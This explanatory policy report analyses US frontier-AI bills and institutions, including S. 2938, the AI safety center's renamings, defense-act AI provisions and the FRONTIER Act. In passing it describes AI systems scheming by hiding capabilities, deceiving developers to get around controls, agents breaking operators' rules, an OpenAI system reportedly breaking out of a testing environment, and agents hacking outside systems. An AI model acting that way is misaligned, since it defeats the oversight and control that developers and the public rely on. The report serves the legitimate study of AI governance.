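Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, introduced on 29 September 2025, is mainly for gathering information. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the test data it needs to design permanent oversight. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to participate. On request, a developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and details of how it was built and trained.

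No one could release a covered model, even as an open model, without meeting those two duties. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, in the range of what a leading model costs to develop.

The programme would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams, who try to break a system as a skilled adversary would. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks found. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The plan would also cover monitoring AI hardware and whether to create a new agency. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the department would have only 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The department would update the plan every year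 until the programme ended after seven years, unless Congress renewed it.

S. 2938 covers far more kinds of harm than S. 5616, including loss of control, "scheming" (when a system deceives the people who run it, for example by hiding what it can do), and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Unlike hidden abilities, which a red team can check for, job losses can't be measured in a laboratory test. The labor clause makes more sense as politics, because having jobs in the bill helps a Republican with Hawley's concerns. He said in a statement that labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

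### Is it a license?

Much of the press described S. 2938 as a government approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment".

S. 2938 would ban release only for developers that fail to participate in testing or to supply what the Secretary requests. A license normally requires the applicant to meet some standard and lets an official refuse anyone who doesn't, but this bill sets no passing standard and gives nobody the power to refuse. If tests showed that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, the bill would not stop a developer that had cooperated fully from releasing it. S. 5616, which its sponsors described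 as having a presumption of approval, would have let an official block that release.

Still, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has a point when he calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test. An Energy Secretary who wanted to delay a model could say that participation isn't complete until the tests are over, or could keep requesting more material. A court might not accept this, but a company facing penalties of at least $1 million a day might prefer to wait than to risk them. A determined official could therefore use S. 2938 somewhat like a license, though it isn't one. Defining participation and adding a deadline like the 90 days in S. 5616 would fix most of this.

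### Objections and replies

Requiring developers to hand over weights creates a security risk, because thieves could steal the government's copy and run the model without the developer's safeguards. S. 5616 required procedures to protect the sensitive information that companies gave the government, but S. 2938 has no such clause. Its sponsors argue for disclosure because they say companies have told the public too little. Sen. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the programme would "ensure real transparency", and Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing. Those are reasons for the government to examine a model, but they don't explain how it would keep the weights safe. The best available answer is that the Energy Department already handles classified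 information and nuclear secrets.

That experience is also the main argument for giving the department this job. The Romney group had listed the department among its four options because of its national laboratories, high-performance computing work and handling of restricted data. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted that industry and civil liberties advocates would both question the choice of an energy agency over an alternative such as an independent commission. The choice could be revisited under the bill, because the department's own plan would have to address whether another body should take over.

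Reason was more worried about cost, arguing that compliance would take time and money that developers could have used to keep America's lead in AI. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported on the day of the bill's introduction that the White House was also warning that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China. Hawley called the tests "common-sense". Brad Carson, the president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supported the bill, saying that if the companies are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about overseeing it.

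Carson's argument is fairly persuasive, since testing costs little compared with the stakes the companies themselves describe. But S. 2938 authorizes no money for the Energy Department, a problem neither side made much of. The programme would depend on existing budgets or a later appropriation, and developers have good reason to fear that mandatory testing would begin without enough testers.

If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the bill would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", but would not authorize anyone to carry them out. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) incorrectly states that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology".

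Some supporters of regulation found the bill too weak. Daniel Ho, a professor at Stanford, has warned that testing before release "is not enough" because some dangers appear only in use. He wants developers to report harmful events after release. Hawley and Blumenthal had made such reporting a condition of a license in 2023 but left it out of S. 2938.

MIRI liked the bill, but in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) it criticized the lack of required disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally, since a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. The bill is arguably a little better than MIRI suggested, because it counts a company as a covered developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and the Secretary could perhaps request information at that stage. But no one has to tell the Secretary that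 a run is starting, so officials might not know to ask.

### The request for a vote in 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued in the letter, which Solender quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Speaker Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

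Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were discussing requiring developers to take reasonable care and allowing government auditors to test their products. They were also discussing letting the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge such a block in federal court. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

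The next day, at a subcommittee hearing, Hawley called for another approach, a law that would make companies liable for AI agents they had designed recklessly and users liable for agents they had deployed recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to talk about holding the companies accountable instead. He may still have supported testing, since the 2023 framework had also combined it with the right to sue. But a liability law applies after the damage, and a company that causes a large enough catastrophe can't pay for it.

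S. 2938 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. He told reporters in November that he hoped both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### What carried over

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Romney group's framework (2024) | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
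|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | New independent body | Four options | New office in Commerce | Energy Department |
| Compute threshold | None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Power to refuse a release | Yes, through licenses | Yes, through licenses | Yes, after a review | No |
| Tests for loss of control | Not mentioned | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | No | No |

Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together for three years, but their 2025 bill keeps little of their 2023 framework. Licensing became something the Energy Department might later recommend to Congress. The bill omits the independent body, the public database of models and the right to sue, though Hawley took up liability in separate bills.

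Some of the wording in S. 2938 looks more like that of the Romney group's bill, S. 5616. The two bills define "deploy" almost word for word the same way, down to access "outside the custody of the developer", and both count a company as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run". Hawley and Blumenthal's staff may have borrowed from the lapsed bill, or both offices may have used an older draft. Either way, the wording was reused after Romney, the lead sponsor of S. 5616, had left the Senate. Both bills also include a fine of $1 million a day, which is the maximum in S. 5616 and the minimum in S. 2938.

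The Romney group openly took the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both kept it after the order ended, apparently because drafters find it easier to reuse a figure than to defend a new one.

S. 2938 left out the strongest provision of S. 5616, the power to block a release. That power came back in the Senate talks of September 2026, with a role for the courts that the Romney group had not spelled out, and the FRONTIER Act provides for emergency orders. The executive branch has also acted without a statute. In June 2026, according to ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. Developers restricted this way lack the published test,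 90-day limit and appeal to the Commerce Secretary that S. 5616 would have provided.

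## The US AI safety institute and the annual defense act

While senators debated licenses, the Commerce Department began building the capacity to test AI models. In November 2023 it set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small body not named in any statute. Supporters in Congress tried to write the institute into law, but their effort failed in December 2024. Congress did enact several smaller measures on advanced AI in these years by attaching them to the annual defense authorization act.

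### Biden's order and its legal basis

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order can't create new powers, so each part of Biden's order had to draw on a law Congress had already passed.

The order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. S. 5616 later reused that figure. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

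The institute could outlive the executive order, unlike the reporting duties, because it had a different legal basis. The order never mentioned an institute, although NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* and most press accounts describe it as the order's creation. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidelines and tests for advanced AI, and the department then created the institute inside NIST to do the work. NIST already had general authority to research and publish voluntary standards, and Congress had extended that authority to AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021.

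NIST's standards are voluntary, so the institute couldn't require companies to give it access to their models and relied on agreements instead. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

### The attempt to write the institute into law

The main Senate bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, one of the four hosts of Schumer's forums. It would have authorized the institute within NIST and kept its standards voluntary. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the House task force on AI, sponsored a House version that would also have changed the institute's name.

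The bill had unusually broad support. In October 2024 a group that included Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to Congress in favor of it, arguing that a permanent body would help the United States keep its influence over technical standards. According to NOTUS, the Republican Mike Rounds supported it because he didn't want every federal agency trying to hire its own AI experts when one office could serve them all.

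The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 in July 2024 over the opposition of its senior Republican, Ted Cruz. He offered an amendment that would have replaced the bill's text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it. Axios reported that no other senator supported the amendment.

Neither version of the bill provided any money. The institute was running on $10 million that Congress had granted in March 2024, and Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that without more money the authorization was "just noise." Authorization alone would not have paid for testers, but it would have stopped Trump, who had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, from closing the institute on his own authority.

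### Why the December package failed

Supporters hoped to pass the bill as part of a package of AI measures attached to must-pass legislation before the Congress ended. The package collapsed in December 2024, and Schumer and Cruz gave different reasons.

Schumer told the Senate that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. After the election, he said, Senate Republicans chose to abandon more than a year of work. Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, objected to the bills, which he saw as extending the Democrats' approach to regulation.

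Schumer's version doesn't fit S. 4178 very well. Cruz had tried to gut the bill in July, more than three months before the election, but Rounds added his name to it in the weeks afterward. Axios attributed the bill's failure to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, a much smaller group than Schumer's phrase suggests.

But Schumer was probably right that the election mattered. Republicans were weeks away from controlling the White House and both chambers, so a senator who disliked the package lost little by waiting. A few determined opponents can keep a measure out of a must-pass bill, since party leaders don't want to endanger the whole bill over one part of it. The last chance was a year-end spending bill, but Axios reported that its text, unveiled on 17 December, left out the AI regulation that sponsors had fought for.

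Young said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to the policy, which was a bit unfair to Cruz's side. Opponents of regulation could reasonably worry that voluntary federal standards can become hard to refuse once courts, insurers and customers expect companies to follow them. Young was willing to rename and edit the bill to meet such concerns, and he planned to reintroduce it. S. 4178 lapsed on 3 January 2025.

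### Two new names

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting duties. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also wanted it to assess rival countries' AI systems and resist foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies.

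The center was renamed again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares it with the original institute.

| | Institute in 2024 | Center in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agency | NIST | NIST |
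| Statute of its own | None | None |
| Federal funding | $10 million | $10 million a year |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Stated purpose | AI safety | National security risks, standards and American competitiveness |
| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director, who also heads NIST |
| Results of model tests | Published for some models | No longer published |

The table has changed a lot, but almost entirely in its bottom half. In the terms used for the other cases, the institute was renamed and given a new purpose, though much of its technical work continued.

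One example is the institute's research agreement with the company Scale AI, signed in February 2025, after the revocation and before the first renaming. The agreement produced its first test in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which got about half the answers right. The best model got roughly 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

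That information is useful to a government worried about chemical weapons, and it helps explain why officials want their own tests. Scale keeps the questions private because developers can train their models on any test that circulates widely. But the need to keep the questions secret is a poor reason to withhold the scores.

The center seems to have been withholding its results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, described a "tiny" body that had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

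Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A better-funded center would still be of limited use to Congress if it published nothing, because Congress needs the test results to decide whether a law is necessary.

The center has still published some guidance. In October it issued ten practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the steps include shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices are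 voluntary, so a developer that wants to keep an incident quiet can ignore them.

### Would a statute have helped?

The House Science Committee tried again on 25 June 2026, voting unanimously for an Obernolte bill to put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Like S. 2938, the bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it becomes law first.

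According to the AP, the center's $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It is only about a seventh of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated as the computing cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations.

The NSA's AI Security Center suggests what the institute would gain from a statute. Like the institute, it began in 2023 without one. Congress provided one in the defense act for fiscal 2025, according to Lawfare, in the same month that the package containing the institute's bill fell apart. A year later, in the next defense act, Congress also told the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The center had the advantage of belonging to a defense agency, so it fit naturally in a defense bill and nobody had to argue that it was a regulator.

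A statute didn't prevent its name from changing, though. The October guidance calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center. A law authorizing the institute would probably have protected its existence and listed duties, but would not have guaranteed funding or a permanent director. Congress would have to write a publication requirement into the law to keep test results public.

### The Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence

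The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the main ones. The most relevant to frontier risk is section 1535, which creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Defense Department. It resembles a bill that Senator Rounds introduced in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). The enacted version has a vaguer title but the same deadline for setting up the committee, 1 April 2026.

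AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other members are senior officers or under secretaries. They have to:

- forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence, and when;
- assess what adversaries are doing to develop or use it;
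- write a policy for evaluating and governing systems more advanced than any that exist now;
- plan how commanders would keep control of such systems, including how humans could override them.

Section 1535 gives the Pentagon part of the work on AGI that the Senate roadmap, which Rounds helped write, had proposed for congressional committees. The section does not define AGI, so the steering committee can choose a working definition and change it later.

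The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public unclassified version. The committee closes on 31 December 2027. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the department had set up the committee or that it had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require the department to announce either event, and the report is not yet due, so the committee may be meeting privately.

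The committee may accomplish little, because Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and its members already have demanding full-time jobs. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will send junior staff, who will draft something to meet the deadline and leave the hard disagreements for later. If the committee began on time and met quarterly, it would hold only three or four meetings before reporting.

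Some pressure from Congress might help. In March 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter suggested good questions for the committee, including whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect secret AI development in China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

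The steering committee therefore has the legal force that the institute lacks, but so far it has achieved less. A legal duty to hold meetings doesn't supply people who want to do the work or companies willing to cooperate. The institute had both, and it kept testing models through two changes of name.

### Other provisions of the 2026 act

Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the AI models that the Defense Department uses. The team must finish a standard assessment method by June 2027 and assess the department's major systems by January 2028, by which time developers will have replaced most of today's models. The definition of a major system excludes systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be among those excluded.

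Section 1513 comes closest to putting a duty on developers. It requires the department to write security standards for AI systems, covering threats such as insiders and tampering with training data, and to apply them to its contractors. Only frontier developers that sell to the Pentagon would have to comply. The department must also weigh the standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

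All of these provisions cover the government's own use of AI or the terms on which it buys AI. That is probably why they passed, since they fit the defense committees' jurisdiction and no company needed to fight them to protect its other business.

An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would make preparing for AGI a standing duty of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, so the work would not depend on a committee that closes in 2027.

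### Chip controls in the 2027 bill

The proposals for the fiscal 2027 act are much more ambitious, because they would restrict what private companies can sell. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version contained three measures on chips:

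- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely in data centers abroad.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track exported chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.
- **The Match Act** would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and extend American controls to foreign suppliers if negotiations failed.

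The measures then cleared what may have been their hardest step. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The final text was not yet public. Eastland describes a ban on advanced chip sales lasting at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. Negotiators had also softened the Match Act, which would now let equipment makers service restricted machines in China with American permission.

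A year earlier, a similar measure from Banks, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage. It would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and lawmakers took it out of the 2026 act. Even in a must-pass bill, a measure can be removed when a powerful company and the president both oppose it. This time the White House suggested changes without endorsing the measures. Nvidia was also in a weaker position, because officials were investigating whether one of its large customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, had helped get restricted chips to China.

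The chip measures would slow some Chinese developers but would impose no safety requirements on American ones. They could still help with frontier risk indirectly, because a government that can locate advanced chips could more easily check who is able to train a frontier model.

They would also make the controls harder to reverse. The Commerce Department now decides which chips companies may sell to China, which is how the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a president who wanted to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips while the ban lasted would need Congress to change the law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defense bill, and Trump had to sign it.

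## The FRONTIER Act of 2026

Most of the AI provisions in the defense acts bind the government or its contractors. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would instead bind AI developers, requiring them to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would also create a power to stop a dangerous model. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill's rules the "most comprehensive and strongest" yet seen at the federal level. "Comprehensive" is fair, but "strongest" is debatable because S. 5616 would have let an official block a model's release without showing that a disaster was imminent.

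### From a 269-page draft to a bill

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House task force, has a graduate degree in AI and made his fortune in video games. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

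Two other representatives from each party backed the draft, as did the trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council. Unions and consumer groups attacked its freeze on state laws. Ted Lieu, who had co-chaired the task force with Obernolte, joined other Democrats in saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

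The draft's writers split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee over the summer. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The proposal changed a good deal in the seven weeks between the discussion draft and H.R. 9925. The draft put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and those duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). H.R. 9925 uses a more complicated test of company size, and its duties, if enacted, would have no expiry date.

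MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the draft gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorized $100 million a year for the center until fiscal 2029. H.R. 9925 instead gives oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and authorizes no funding. The Under Secretary could charge developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The bill also omits the draft's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

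### Three tiers and three companies

The text of the bill, which LegiScan links to, sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developer:** has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total.
- **Large frontier developer:** has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.
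- **Very large frontier developer:** has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. Three invented companies, all with a model above the compute threshold, show how the test works:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer |
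| Birch | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large |
| Cedar | $60 billion | $80 billion | Very large |

Cedar is the kind of company the sponsors had in mind. Alder is an investor-funded research company that has barely started selling anything. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for one 10^26 run costs $70 million, so Alder's spending would pay for about 40 such runs. But its revenue is too low for the large tier, so most of the bill does not apply to it. Birch spends enough for the large tier but also has too little revenue.

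Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defended the tiers as sparing "startups and innovators" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good argument for the spending test, which already excludes universities and small firms. It doesn't justify the revenue test, because having few customers doesn't make a company's model safer. Congress could bring Alder into the large tier by deleting the revenue test.

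The bill adds up the figures of affiliated companies, so Alder would probably move to the top tier if Cedar bought it. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer might argue that a subsidiary Cedar owned directly isn't an affiliate. This looks like a drafting error, which a committee could easily fix.

The Under Secretary would have to review all the thresholds, including those for revenue and spending, at least every two years. The bill allows only increases, so the Under Secretary could not lower a threshold after finding it too high.

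### What each company would have to do

Alder would have to publish a transparency report whenever it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of risk assessments under the developer's safety framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so Alder could truthfully report that it had no results. It would not have to publish a report for a model it used only inside the company.

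Alder would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened. If someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Four kinds of incident count:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
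- loss of control of a model;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The week the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken out of a testing environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the case and said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill might well have forced OpenAI to report it, because a loss of control must be reported however little damage it does. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that the breakout didn't qualify.

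The bill would also have kept incident reports confidential. State attorneys general could have signed up to receive them, and Congress would have received anonymized totals once a year from January 2028, but the public would not have learned which company had lost control of which AI system.

Birch would have the same duties as Alder and several more. Within a year of enactment, it would have to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The framework would have to include Birch's risk thresholds, its protections for model weights and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Birch would also have to follow the framework and explain any major change within 30 days. Many companies already publish such documents voluntarily, and the bill would let a prosecutor enforce the commitments in them.

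An outside auditor would check Birch's compliance every year, and Birch would have to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed. Birch would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This requirement partly addresses MIRI's complaint that S. 2938 neglected internal use. Alder, which might keep its best model in-house for years, would not have to send these summaries.

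Under the bill's most unusual provision, Cedar would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess it continuously. Unlike the annual auditor, who checks whether a company followed its own framework, the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards were good enough.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time. Cedar would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the response was adequate. By day 30, Cedar would have to send the government that judgment and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information made an earlier favorable finding wrong, the IVO would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days.

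Cedar could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports, but the bill doesn't list failing to reduce risk to an acceptable level as a violation. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrective actions compulsory. Without such rules, Cedar could ignore the advice and avoid a fine by replying on time that it planned to do very little. Publicity would then be the main pressure on it to act, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

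The duty to hire an IVO also begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for a client, so an Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could block the duty indefinitely by refusing every application. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so a hostile administration could easily appoint someone who would do this.

The enforcement provisions are more durable because they would not depend entirely on the administration in power. State attorneys general who signed up could sue developers over the reporting, audit and assessment duties. The US Attorney General could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations, but the state could continue if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it.

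### How an emergency order would work

The emergency power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official. An order could restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company, and it could apply to any of the three companies, Alder included. Suppose the government serves an order on 1 March:

1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary first decides provisionally that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
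2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect on 1 March and lasts no more than 45 days, until 15 April. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has until 11 March to request one. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, which means 10 April at the latest, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. **Final order.** This needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons, and the Secretary must issue it before the provisional order runs out. An order issued on 14 April would end on 13 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
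5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. Judges can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger passes. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for most other breaches. One violation lasting all 45 days of a provisional order could therefore cost $450 million. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

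Orders would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could evade an order by retraining the model slightly. But an order would do little about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

A developer could reasonably object to step 3. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. If the Secretary let a mistaken order lapse, the developer might lose six weeks of business and never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. A short delay before court review is probably still worthwhile, because a released model's weights can spread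 in hours. Congress could let a judge examine any provisional order after two weeks without slowing enforcement much.

The Secretary's power to act depends largely on the word "imminent", which the bill defines badly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable chance of harm, which can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act against any model that posed a catastrophic risk. A court might require something more urgent, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing. The interpretation also affects what Cedar's IVO must report, because it has to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

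The same section would also limit the government. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials cited such a risk to repeat the informal limits of June 2026, a developer could ask a court to stop them. Officials might be able to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as espionage, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House might comply without going to court.

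### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident is only part of the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must do at least one of these things:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
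- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

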